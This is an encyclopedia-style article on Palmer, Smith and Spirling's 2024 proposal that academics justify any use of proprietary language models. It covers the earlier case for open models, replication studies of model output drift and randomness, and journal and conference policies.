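# Palmer, Smith and Spirling on justifying proprietary language models in research

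## Spirling's 2023 case for open models in science

In April 2023, Arthur Spirling, a political and data scientist then at New York University, made a broad case for open models in a one-page article in *Nature*. Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) extended that case in *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, a two-page comment published that January in *Nature Computational Science*. They proposed that academics who use language models as research instruments should choose open models by default, and should explain why if they use a company's proprietary model.

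### What a researcher can see and control

A language model computes how probable each possible next word is, given some text. A chatbot produces sentences by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers (often billions of them) that the developers set by training. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar explain in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) that training usually has two stages. Developers first train the model to predict words across a very large general corpus, such as the Common Crawl collection of web pages, and then train it further on narrower datasets for tasks like answering questions.

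Social scientists often use such models for annotation, which means assigning texts to categories so that they can count and analyse them. Suppose a political scientist has 50,000 parliamentary speeches and wants to know whether hostility rises before elections. She writes an instruction (a prompt) asking whether a speech is hostile, and a short program sends it to a model with each speech and receives a label. She compares a sample of the labels with ones people assigned by hand, and if they match well enough, she uses all 50,000 in a regression. Her finding then depends on how one model labelled the speeches on the days she ran it.

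How far she can inspect or repeat that step depends on what the model's owner has released. She can reach a proprietary, or closed, model only through a chat page or an API, the interface through which her program sends text to the company's servers and gets the output back. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, list other components behind that interface that can affect the answer, including hidden instructions from the company, filters and web search. A filter against offensive language, for example, might alter the labels of the most hostile speeches, and she couldn't tell the filter's effect from the model's. She also usually can't find out how close the model came to choosing a different label. Some APIs return probabilities for the text they output, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed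 model that gives the probability of a word the user chooses.

An open-weight model removes most of these obstacles. Anyone with the hardware can download, store and run its weights, so the researcher can keep the exact file that labelled her speeches and see the probabilities of "hostile" and "not hostile" for each one. She doesn't need her own hardware, because hosting companies also offer open-weight models through APIs. A model is open-weight if its weights can be downloaded, and the same company may offer both open-weight and proprietary models. Google, for example, offers Gemma for download but keeps Gemini proprietary.

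Even with open weights, she doesn't know what data the model was trained on. If the speeches were on the web along with someone's hand-made labels, the training data may contain the answers to her test, which would inflate the model's accuracy on her sample. To check, she needs a fully open model, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as examples. The developers of these models have also released checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training.

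Spirling's 2023 title includes the term "open-source", which people use for both open-weight and fully open models, and his case depends in part on which meaning is used. Many people apply the term to any model they can download, but the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires detailed information about the training data. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

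### How research came to depend on APIs

Researchers have only recently begun using closed models. The models they studied most in the late 2010s, including Google's BERT and T5 and OpenAI's original GPT, came with open code and weights, so anyone could download a model like BERT and keep it. Michaelov and colleagues add that the models' training data was either open or possible to reconstruct. Two critics, Dingemanse and Cuskley, complain instead that training data has been a guarded secret "ever since BERT". *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) responds to them.

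That changed with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020 without its weights. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on open and closed models in healthcare, the most powerful models after it were also proprietary until Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. Convenience probably mattered as well as power. *TextClass Benchmark* (2024), a project that ranks models on social-science classification tasks, acknowledges that running an open model locally can be more complex than calling OpenAI's API.

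In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tracked the use of large pretrained models of every kind in half a million scientific papers and found that 78% of the models adopted since 2019 were open. That figure includes image-analysis models, which make up 62% of all use in their data and have little to do with annotating text. Growth rates are a better guide to the shift toward closed models. From 2020 through 2023, the use of closed models grew by 423% a year, compared with 24% for open ones, and much of the closed growth was in very large language models.

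In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) counted only language models in about 157,000 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Papers that use a single family of models are the most likely to treat a model as a tool, since papers that compare models need several. In 2023, the year Spirling wrote, 80.9% of these single-family papers used GPT models, so most applied researchers working with text depended on one company.

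Others were objecting to closed models at the time. On 3 April 2023 the blogger Willison (2023) shared Anna Rogers's proposal that researchers in language processing should not have to compare their systems with closed models such as GPT-4. Rogers was concerned with papers about models, while Spirling's comment, seventeen days later, addressed scientists in general, most of whom only want to use a model.

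### What Spirling argued

Spirling's (2023) *Why open-source generative AI models are an ethical way forward for science* starts from the fact that companies do not open their models to independent inspection. ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, the fullest outside account of the article, reports that nobody outside the companies knows which documents they trained their models on, and that the companies may change the training data or their business at any time. Spirling saw this as a threat to research ethics and reproducibility.

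Library catalogues also list the comment as *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science*, and the abstract they carry gives examples of both worries. Spirling asks whether the training data will be the same, and whether the company will still support the technology, when another group tries to replicate a study. His ethical concern is that the unknown training texts might include private messages between social-media users, or writing by children too young to consent legally to sharing it. He concludes that academics, especially those with large online followings, should not push others towards proprietary models.

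Spirling's remedy was for researchers to build open models together. He wanted something like CERN, the international particle-physics organisation, for language models, with more government grants and coordinated national and international efforts. Open projects had less money than companies, so he called on researchers to pool resources and expertise. He also asked for academic codes of conduct, though he expected the first ones to be clumsy and slow to take effect in a field where a model could be obsolete within months. He mainly wanted openness among researchers, though, and thought scientists might need to be cautious about releasing the resulting models to the public.

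Companies were already giving away open models, including Meta's LLaMA and OPT-175B. But ChemistryViews reports the concern that using them would still leave science relying on the goodwill of corporations, which is unstable in the long run.

### Two arguments with different conditions

Later authors cite the comment for its concerns about consent and reproducibility. *TextClass Benchmark*, for instance, mentions both in one sentence. It helps to consider them separately because they rest on different facts and require different degrees of openness.

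The reproducibility argument assumes that companies do change or withdraw models on which published work depends. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would end support for Codex, its programming model, by that Thursday. About a hundred academic papers had used Codex, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. Quiet changes are harder to spot than withdrawals. *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of…* (2023) made the same point as Spirling, that there is no guarantee a provider will leave its model unchanged or tell users when it changes.

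A change in the model must also affect the result to be a problem. If an update flips 200 of the 50,000 speech labels at random, the regression may barely change, but if most of those labels are on speeches by one party, the finding could disappear. Researchers can only learn how large such effects are by measuring them, and several groups have since tried.

This half of Spirling's case assumes that companies will not fix the problem themselves. Michaelov and colleagues say a provider would need to let users specify an exact version, commit to keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and give some assurance that it will keep both promises. They know of no provider that does all this, but a company could answer this half of the case by doing so, without publishing its model's weights.

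Where no company does so, open weights are enough. Spirling's question about whether the training data will be the same does not apply to a stored file, because training on new data produces a new model and leaves the old file unchanged. Differences in hardware and software can still alter the output when the weights are identical, and a model can disappear from the site that hosted it, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record their setup and, where storage and the licence allow, keep a copy of the model.

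Neither a guaranteed version nor a downloadable file addresses the ethics argument. Nobody can tell from LLaMA's weights whose messages went into the training data. Spirling claimed only that the texts might include private messages or children's writing, and objected that outsiders could not find out. That objection is sound for any model with undisclosed data, including open-weight models.

It is harder to fault the researcher than the company. Someone who labels speeches with a finished model does not collect or expose anyone's private messages. To hold her partly responsible, we would have to believe either that scientists should not benefit from material gathered in ways their own ethics boards would refuse, or that using and recommending the company's products helps it continue gathering such material. The second reason fits Spirling's remark about academics with large followings, and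 it is more persuasive against promoting a product than against using it carefully once.

The ethics argument also requires open models to be better on this point, and publishing the training data is not enough to make them so. Stoltz and colleagues observe that the huge corpora behind language models exist because many people wrote blog posts and social-media comments. Those people did not agree to the training of a model just because its developers later posted the dataset, although disclosure does let them, or a researcher, inspect the data and object. Some developers do more than disclose. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research effort, says that it respects opt-outs and removes personal information from the data for its fully open model, Apertus. An opt-out is weaker than consent, but with a closed dataset nobody outside can verify even that opt-outs were respected.

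People often confuse this ethical problem with a separate one. *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) warns about the data that researchers send to a company, such as interview transcripts or voter records. Running an open-weight model on the researcher's own machine solves that problem, whatever data its developers trained it on.

### From BLOOM to the fully open models of 2026

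Spirling gave BLOOM as his example of the kind of model he wanted. ChemistryViews reports that the company Hugging Face built it with more than 1,000 volunteer researchers and some French government money. *Science in the Era of ChatGPT, Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2023) lists it in its references as a multilingual model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM is now mainly of historical interest, and the fully open models of 2026 include OLMo from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI, SmolLM from Hugging Face, and Apertus from two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre.

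These open models differ a good deal in what they can do. The European Open Source AI Index, which records model releases item by item, links to OLMo's training data, fine-tuning data and weights. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, Pythia is useful for studying how models learn, but its largest version scores about as well as guessing on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. Ai2 published that piece on 30 November 2026 to announce five small successors to Pythia in the same spirit, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. Apertus, a publicly developed model at a larger scale, comes close to what Spirling asked for, although it is a national project. Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reports more than four million downloads, but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit its competitiveness.

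Dunivin found that in the first half of 2026, GPT's share of papers using a single model family had fallen to 44.2%, while open-weight families had reached 44.0%. Chinese-developed families made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices, and Alibaba's Qwen alone made up about half. Dunivin doubts that a commitment to openness, of the kind Spirling argued for, explains the rise. If it did, authors at Chinese institutions, who choose open weights more often than others, should also favour open models developed outside China. They do not, since their adjusted rate of choosing such models is 15.0%, against 18.5% for papers with no link to China. Dunivin grants that the data cannot reveal researchers' motives. A group that keeps a copy of Qwen can rerun its annotation whatever Alibaba does next, but it still depends on Alibaba for the next model.

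## The 2024 rule: open by default, proprietary with reasons

Nine months after that article, Spirling and two co-authors proposed a rule that a reviewer could apply to a single paper. They put the rule in their title, which says that using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification. Open models are the default, so an author has to give a reason for choosing GPT-4 but not for choosing an open model. This account of the comment is based on bibliographic records and other authors' descriptions of it.

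Alexis Palmer, a political scientist now at Tulane University, later worked with Spirling and Christopher Barrie on whether researchers can replicate results from language models. Noah A. Smith is a computer scientist at the University of Washington and at Ai2, where he helped lead the work on OLMo. The first OLMo models were released in February 2024, a few weeks after the comment came out. Smith therefore had a stake in researchers choosing open models, though he also knew better than most people what building one requires.

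In 2023 Spirling mainly asked researchers to build open models together. A political scientist who agreed with him could still go on using GPT-4, because she couldn't build a substitute alone. She can follow the 2024 rule by herself, either by switching to an open model or by writing a paragraph that justifies using a proprietary one. An editor can adopt the rule without grant funding. Spirling had also wanted academic codes of conduct, and the rule is short enough to include in one.

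An open-by-default rule is fair only if authors have open models to use. By January 2024 they could download LLaMA, BLOOM and Pythia, among others, but those models are not equally open. If open weights are enough, a researcher can label her speeches with Qwen without justifying the choice, but if only fully open models count, she has to explain why she didn't use something like OLMo. Worries about replicability support the looser reading, since she can keep a copy of Qwen, but Spirling's objection to undisclosed training data supports the stricter one.

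### The rule as a burden of proof

The 2024 rule puts the burden of proof on researchers who want to use a proprietary model, much as regulators require a drug company to show that its drug works. An author with a good reason can still publish a study that relies on GPT-4. But if neither she nor her reviewers can tell which kind of model suits the study better, she should use the open one.

There is a decent case for making the author justify her use of a closed model. She knows her reasons for choosing it, which a reviewer could only guess. She also gets the convenience of the model, but much of the difficulty falls on people who try to repeat her annotation years later, when the model is no longer available. Writing a paragraph of explanation is little work by comparison.

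A paragraph justifying a proprietary model has to contain something a reviewer can check. If a researcher studying hostile speeches writes only that she used GPT-4 because it was state of the art, a reviewer can't do much with that. Suppose she instead reports that GPT-4 agreed with her hand-made labels on 91% of 500 speeches, while the best of three open-weight models agreed on 78% (these numbers are invented). The reviewer can then ask which three she tried, whether they all got the same prompt, and whether the weaker labels would have changed her regression.

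The rule's effect depends on which reasons reviewers accept. If they accept any reason, authors will copy the same sentence from paper to paper and the rule will add little to a requirement to name the model, whereas accepting almost none would make it a ban in practice. Michaelov and colleagues, who cited the comment two years later, knew of no earlier work that had directly analysed when using a closed model is a problem. Authors had therefore been asked to justify using closed models without an agreed test, and Michaelov and colleagues set out to supply one.

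The default is too lenient on authors who pick open models. A small open model may label speeches badly, and bad labels can mislead readers even if anyone can reproduce them. A sensible reviewer would ask every author to compare the model's labels with hand-made ones, and would also ask users of closed models to justify their choice.

### Two proposals from the same period

Rogers and colleagues had proposed a rule in April 2023 that protects authors from having to use closed models as baselines, the existing systems with which language-processing researchers compare their own. Reviewers may object if an expected baseline is missing, and Rogers and colleagues did not want closed models to become the expected baseline, as BERT was for some time. According to Riyo Analytics' *closed ai models make bad baselines* (2023), a repost of their article, they offered reviewers and conference chairs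 this rule: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline." They compared it to the Bender rule, under which authors have to name the languages they studied.

The two rules complement each other. Under Rogers's rule, an author no longer needs to run GPT-4 just because she expects a reviewer to ask for it. The 2024 rule then applies to authors who want to use GPT-4 for their own purposes.

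Rogers and colleagues were stricter about closed models as a subject of research, arguing that nobody can meaningfully study them for the purposes of scientific publication. That seems too strong. A researcher who wants to know what ChatGPT tells people about vaccines has to study ChatGPT, and under the 2024 rule she could justify using it by giving that reason in a sentence.

*The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research* (Ollion, Shen and colleagues, 2024) appeared in the same month as Palmer and colleagues' paper, in the sister journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It addresses social scientists and other researchers and, like Palmer and colleagues' paper, is two pages long. Its title mentions only dangers, but according to the abstract it discusses the merits of proprietary models as well as their limits. The manuscript's file name in the French archive HAL includes the date 30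 November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, so the two groups were probably writing at about the same time.

### What journals and conferences require

Michaelov and colleagues list the comment among works whose authors question whether commercial systems have any place in research. That description is a little harsher than the comment's title, which implies that some uses can be justified. They also know of only one policy on closed models at any research venue, and it resembles Rogers's rule more than Palmer's.

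The policy belongs to ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society in language processing. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers that a request for comparison with a closed model is reasonable only if the comparison is directly relevant to the authors' claim. Otherwise the comparison may mean little, because outsiders know so little about the model and it may have been trained on the test questions. It also warns reviewers not to assume that scientific questions can only be studied with the "best" models. Authors can report a reviewer who ignores this advice.

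Michaelov and colleagues do not mention a second ACL policy that comes nearer to the 2024 rule. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) encourages authors who need language models for their research to use "ethically-sourced and open models". The ACL's executive approved the policy in June 2024, five months after the comment. But the sentence appears in a passage mostly about help with writing, and authors who ignore it don't have to say why.

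Other editors and researchers have focused on disclosure. *What is in your LLM-based framework?*, an August 2024 editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, told authors to mention and clearly describe their use of GPT-4 and other large language models. Gureckis Lab's *Lab AI Policy* (2026) summarises conference rules, including those of ICLR, AAAI and CogSci, which mostly deal with AI-written text and reviewers' use of AI.

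A more detailed effort is GUIDE-LLM, a reporting framework that Stefan Feuerriegel and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. According to MCML (2026), a machine-learning centre in Munich where several of them work, they thought new standards were necessary because a model's answers can change with its version, size, computing setup and standing instructions.

Good reporting doesn't replace a justification. If the company has withdrawn the model, a later researcher can learn from a perfect report which version the first team used, but she can't run it. She still won't know whether the team could have used a different model, and none of these policies requires authors to explain that.

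Michaelov and colleagues want venues to apply the 2024 rule more strictly. They tell researchers to use an open-weight model if they can, and otherwise to document the threats to their conclusions and what they did about them. They say reviewers should insist on this and may reject papers that don't comply. They also suggest that editors and conference chairs consider a checklist at submission.

A journal that adopted this rule would affect many authors. By Dunivin's counts, perhaps half of the papers that used a single model family in the first half of 2026 would have needed a justification, as would at least four in five in 2023. Michaelov and colleagues cite several surveys that found closed models were commonly used, and often increasingly so. This is compatible with Dunivin's figures, because the number of papers using closed models can rise while their share falls.

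Researchers might not resist the rule as much as those figures suggest. *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 816 published authors, 81% of whom had used language models in their work. Respondents generally preferred models from open-source or non-profit providers to those from companies. This is weak evidence about annotation, because respondents most often reported using models to find information and edit text, and least often to analyze or generate data. Half of the research team also worked at Ai2, which makes open models. And a preference stated in a questionnaire doesn't show that respondents would do the work of setting up an open model.

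### Psychology

The proposal has had its clearest follow-up in psychology, with Palmer's involvement. In February 2026, Crockett, McLoughlin and colleagues (2026) offered a workshop called *Ethical and Reproducible use of Large Language Models for Data Analysis* at SPSP, a large conference for social and personality psychologists. They told prospective participants that psychology lagged behind other social sciences in dealing with the risks of commercial models, and that recent work pointed to a second reproducibility crisis. The first came in the 2010s, when psychologists tried to repeat many well-known experiments and often failed. Palmer was on the programme to present the replication study with Barrie and Spirling.

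The organisers also planned demonstrations of open models and invited people to sign up for news of an open pipeline for psychological research. Such help may do as much as any rule to make open models the default, because a psychologist who has never run a model on her own machine has an understandable reason to prefer ChatGPT until someone shows her how.

The four speakers also made their case in *Nature Reviews Psychology*. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) ask psychologists to prioritise open models and to standardise how they report their methods. This combines the 2024 default with the kind of reporting that GUIDE-LLM is meant to improve.

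Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, urges colleagues to "insist on using open-source models with transparent documentation". Some of Crockett's reasons are familiar, such as undisclosed training data and outputs that change over time. Another is that the chief executives who control proprietary models have very different goals from scientists. Publishing the training data and freezing every version of a model would not answer that objection, and downloading Qwen only partly answers it. Taking the objection seriously leads back to Spirling's proposal that researchers build their own models.

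### Closed software and purity tests

Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of the 2024 comment, but people writing about related topics have made points that count against it.

One objection to the rule is that researchers already use closed tools. Vilhuber (2024), in *Reproducibility in an AI World*, compared AI systems with commercial software and external APIs, which economists have used for years. Vilhuber is the data editor for the American Economic Association's journals and has dealt with more than 1,700 replication packages, the bundles of code and data that let others rerun a study. He concluded that AI is "not special" for reproducibility, though it magnifies the difficulties. He wasn't arguing against Palmer and colleagues, but if he is right, it seems odd to require a reason for using GPT-4 and not for using a commercial statistics program such as Stata.

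Vilhuber's example gives the objection some support. He tried to rerun a script from a 2023 economics paper that called GPT-4. The replication package didn't list the software versions it needed, and OpenAI had since dropped support for a function the script used. Once he had fixed these problems and paid for access, the script ran and produced a list of 20 ways AI might worsen inequality, which differed from the original list. As he stresses, most of the problems were ordinary software problems. The difference between the lists is also poor evidence that OpenAI had changed the model, because language models usually choose words partly at random, so an open model might also have produced two different lists.

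Economists are not especially strict about ordinary code, either. Vilhuber reports that only 31% of 8,280 replication packages from about 20 leading economics journals included a main script to run the whole analysis. An editor who worries about GPT-4 should worry about this too.

Still, a language model differs from Stata in an important way. Textbooks define what a regression is, so anyone who doubts Stata's answer can compute it in another program. There is no such definition of the label GPT-4 should give a speech. Other people can judge whether a label is sensible, but they have to run GPT-4 to find out whether it really produces those 50,000 labels. External APIs such as Google Translate are a closer match to language models, and it is fair to ask economists whose results depend on them for reasons too.

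Economists have a similar custom for data. Vilhuber asks authors whether they can share their analysis data and, if not, why not, so openness is already the default and exceptions need reasons. He briefly considers whether models are data or software, and treats them as software. If journals treated them as data, the 2024 rule would hardly be new.

Williams, a political scientist, objects to the demand for reasons itself in *Purity Tests for Academic Research Are Dirty* (2026). Williams discusses language models in general, and is tired of both colleagues who think everyone should use them and colleagues who think nobody should. Williams would judge research by the final product, and hopes that both users and abstainers can "stop justifying their practices".

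This is persuasive for the uses Williams describes, such as having Claude proofread a draft or add comments to code. A researcher can check the result before publishing, and the findings don't depend on which model she used. But when a model labels 50,000 speeches, those labels are part of the evidence. Williams expects both camps to agree that academics should produce replicable work, and readers can't judge whether a finding is replicable without knowing whether the model behind it will still be available.

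Williams has a stronger case when he worries about how such demands affect people. For *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, Felix Navarro (2026) interviewed 18 human–computer interaction researchers who had written papers about systems that include a language model. They felt that reviewers held these papers to uniquely sceptical and inconsistent standards. To win reviewers' trust, they added technical evaluations and justified their use of the model, but they also played down its presence in the paper. They challenged blanket instructions to use open models, and defended their use of proprietary ones despite ethical concerns.

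It is worrying when authors play down their use of the model, because a reader is worse off with an author who obscures how much she relied on GPT-4 than with one who discloses it and gives no reason. Eighteen interviews can't show how often this happens, and the authors interviewed were describing suspicious reviewers rather than a published rule. A published rule might even help with the inconsistency, since authors would know beforehand what reviewers would ask, but it would have to specify which answers are good enough.

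## Testing whether results from proprietary models can be replicated

The 2024 rule rests partly on the factual claim that repeating work done with a proprietary model may not give the same result. Palmer, Spirling and Christopher Barrie tested this in *Replication for Language Models*, a 2024 working paper. They call a result replicable if the same data, code and model produce it again (some fields call this reproducible). They call it robust if the same data give similar findings with a different reasonable model, version or prompt.

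### How a result can fail to come back

A company can change a model without changing its name. A name such as "gpt-4o" often points to whichever version the company currently recommends, so a script that a researcher ran in May may get its labels from a different model in November. She can avoid this by requesting a dated version, called a snapshot. OpenAI says it doesn't change snapshots in ways that affect their output, but Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) note in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* that nobody has yet shown how well OpenAI keeps this promise.

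A snapshot is also available only until the company retires it. Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun 18 software-engineering studies from 2024 that used OpenAI models and had shared their code and data. They could run only five, of which two partly matched the published results and none matched fully. Retired models caused problems in five of the 18 studies, but missing files and unspecified software versions each caused problems in six, so many of these studies would have failed with an open model too.

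Even when a study can be rerun, the results can be hard to interpret. One of the five studies reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. In 15 attempts, Angermeir and colleagues never got above 56%. The original team hadn't recorded which version of GPT-4 it used, so the gap may be due to a change in the model or to something else.

Randomness is another cause. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable word. Researchers who want stable labels have therefore often set it to zero, but this is now hard to do. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven current commercial models, each through two services. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected a temperature of zero, and four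 more accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it.

Suzuki asked the models whether documents about blood glucose meters met particular requirements, sending the same 70 requests five times a day on two days. Twelve of the 14 combinations changed at least one label. The least stable changed its label on 18 of the 70 requests within a day. One Gemini model gave the same labels throughout each day but changed a few overnight. Suzuki's company built a self-hosted alternative, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the test is simple to repeat.

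Labels can vary even at a true temperature of zero because of how the hardware does arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A busy server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order of its additions. If "hostile" and "not hostile" are almost tied for one of the researcher's speeches, a difference in the last digits may change the label.

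A researcher using open weights can prevent this variation only if she also controls the machine. Suzuki ran Gemma 4 on one server with settings that make each answer independent of the other requests, and all 700 outputs were identical. When Suzuki turned those settings off and ran eight requests at a time, the output varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the label varied on five. Moving Suzuki's whole system to a different kind of graphics processor changed 34 of 776 labels.

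Many researchers use open-weight models through hosting services instead of running them on their own hardware. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, classified sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosting companies. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. On the team's own hardware, at a temperature of zero, every sentence got the same label each time. Readers of a study that used an open-weight model therefore also need to know where the model ran.

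*Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports a starker contrast. In 4,104 experiments at temperature zero, models accessed through an API reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run on local machines. But these figures exaggerate the problem for annotation if a reworded explanation counts as a failure even when the label is the same.

### What Barrie, Palmer and Spirling found

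The political scientists Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) give the fullest published account of the working paper in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, a chapter of a forthcoming book. To measure variation within a model, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling gave the same model the same labelling tasks again over several months, and separately repeated a task many times and averaged the output. They also gave one task to different models and versions to measure variation across models.

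They found substantial variation of both kinds. Variation within a model was enough to affect the regression coefficients and other statistics that researchers calculate from the labels, and could change whether a finding was statistically significant. They also had crowd workers, who are paid online for small tasks, do the labelling over repeated rounds. The language models varied more from run to run than the workers did, except for a Llama model installed on a local machine, which varied less.

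Palmer, Smith and Spirling's verdict that proprietary models are neither replicable nor robust is easiest to understand by comparison with two older methods. If a political scientist publishes her data and code, others can regenerate her regression exactly, although they may need the same software environment. Crowd labelling can't be repeated exactly, because nobody can rehire the same workers in the same state of mind. But a new crowd's combined judgments should come close to the old one's, so the finding doesn't depend on particular people. A proprietary model has neither advantage. Other researchers can't regenerate its labels exactly, and the finding depends on one company's product, which the company may alter or withdraw, and other models may produce different labels.

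Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of this but make two criticisms. One is that the Llama result does not fit well with a warning about language models in general. If a locally installed model is steadier than human coders, the problem may be mainly with proprietary models. This criticizes the paper's framing but strengthens the case for the 2024 rule. One local installation is weak evidence, but Suzuki's and Higton's results support the same conclusion.

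They also object that the comparison with people was uneven because it set several models against a single pool of crowd workers, which will naturally look more consistent. A fairer test would use several pools, such as three new groups of research assistants each month, and nobody knows how stable those would be. This is a good objection to any claim that people are more robust than models. It seems to have less force against the run-to-run results, which compare a model with its own earlier answers.

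### Replicating a distribution

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera treat each run of a language model as one draw from a distribution of possible results, so they think exact repetition is the wrong test. They propose that researchers run an annotation several times and report the average and the spread. They would count a later team as replicating the work if its results fall within margins set in advance. They suggest a margin of two standard deviations around the reported average performance, and similar margins for the spread, the number of individual labels that change, and the downstream coefficients.

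They measure performance with the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of speeches the model called hostile that really are hostile, and recall is the share of hostile speeches that it found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. A model that labels every speech hostile has perfect recall, but if only a tenth of the speeches are hostile, its precision is 0.1 and its F1 is about 0.18.

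On a task about political advertising, three runs of Gemma 4 scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. The average is 0.5132 and the standard deviation about 0.001, so a replication would have to score between about 0.511 and 0.515. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, but these scores suggest the model is very consistent. The scores are also mediocre, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera stress that a stable measure can still be biased. They want researchers to compare the coefficients as well, because two runs can have the same F1 while making mistakes on different speeches.

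This standard is sensible, and it accounts for chance variation more fairly than requiring identical labels. But it doesn't solve the other problems with proprietary models. A later team can't sample from a retired model. And if a company changes the model or how it runs it, the distribution of outputs may change too, so even a careful average from one week may be a poor guide to the next.

### Do proprietary models stay the same over time?

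An early attempt to answer this shows how easy it is to misread a change. In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from about 98% in March to about 2% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, noticed that every number in the test was prime. When they tested numbers that weren't prime, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version almost none. GPT-4's usual answer had changed, but neither version could reliably tell primes from other numbers.

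Those versions are long out of date, and Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the result didn't show GPT-4 getting worse at mathematics. But a change in the model's usual guess is still a problem for annotation, because it can shift all the unclear labels in the same direction.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, followed 12 models from 23 July to 12 November 2024, asking them more than 12,000 questions almost every day. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from that model's average answer to the same question. Some of the models had no internet access, so news about the election couldn't explain changes in their answers. The researchers also set the temperature of these models to zero, which should have ruled out deliberate randomness as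 a cause.

The answers still fluctuated irregularly, more for Gemini 1.0 Pro than for Claude 3 Haiku. They also shifted suddenly and lastingly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October shift occurred because Cen and colleagues had requested "gpt-4o" without a date, and OpenAI moved that name from its May version to its August version. The team could not explain the other two shifts. The one on 3 September affected several Claude and GPT models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which the team had specified a dated version.

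It would be odd for rival companies to change their models on the same day. The study's Perplexity model also switched versions on 3 September, so something in the researchers' own software may have changed then too. Most of the shifts were small. Before that date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered one question about the vote by saying that accurate prediction wasn't possible. Afterwards, it apologised and said it couldn't predict the result. Such a change might never alter a label, but the study cost more than $33,000 to run, and a political scientist with 50,000 speeches can't monitor her model this closely to find out whether it does.

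Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, avoided the problem of version names by using a single dated snapshot of GPT-4o. They gave it one physics task ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, 6,930 times in all, and scored each solution from 0 to 1. They set the temperature at 1, so they expected individual answers to differ, but they wanted to know whether the average score depended on when they asked.

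The averages did not drift over the three months, which is mildly good news for snapshots. But they rose and fell in regular cycles, which accounted for 20.3% of their variance and moved the score by up to 0.139 from peak to trough. The researchers found these cycles with Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into waves of different lengths. They found no clear 24-hour wave, but they did find one of about 21 hours, which is what a daily rhythm produces if its strength varies over the week. One cycle a day plus one cycle a week makes 8/7 of a cycle a day, or 21 hours per cycle. The matching slower wave should have lasted 28 hours, but the nearest one they found lasted 30.9. They attributed this looser fit to the method's limited precision.

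Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that OpenAI's servers are the cause, since a provider might save computing power at busy times by using a compressed copy of the model, but they could not check this. They also tested only one physics task on one model, so their result can't show how common such cycles are, and labelling a speech may be less sensitive to them than solving a physics problem. Still, a researcher who uses an API can easily spread her repeated runs over different hours and days, which will give her a more accurate estimate of how much the results vary.

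### What open weights leave unsettled

A researcher who runs Gemma on her own machine can remove nearly all of this variation. But she still has to choose between models such as Gemma and Llama and decide how to word her prompt, and either choice may change her finding. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling discussed the effect of prompts but did not test it. Krakowska, Rauner and Schoonvelde point out that most evaluations try only one model or configuration, so researchers know little about how model, size and prompt interact. They compared six open-weight models on four political science tasks, holding the hardware and prompt templates fixed.

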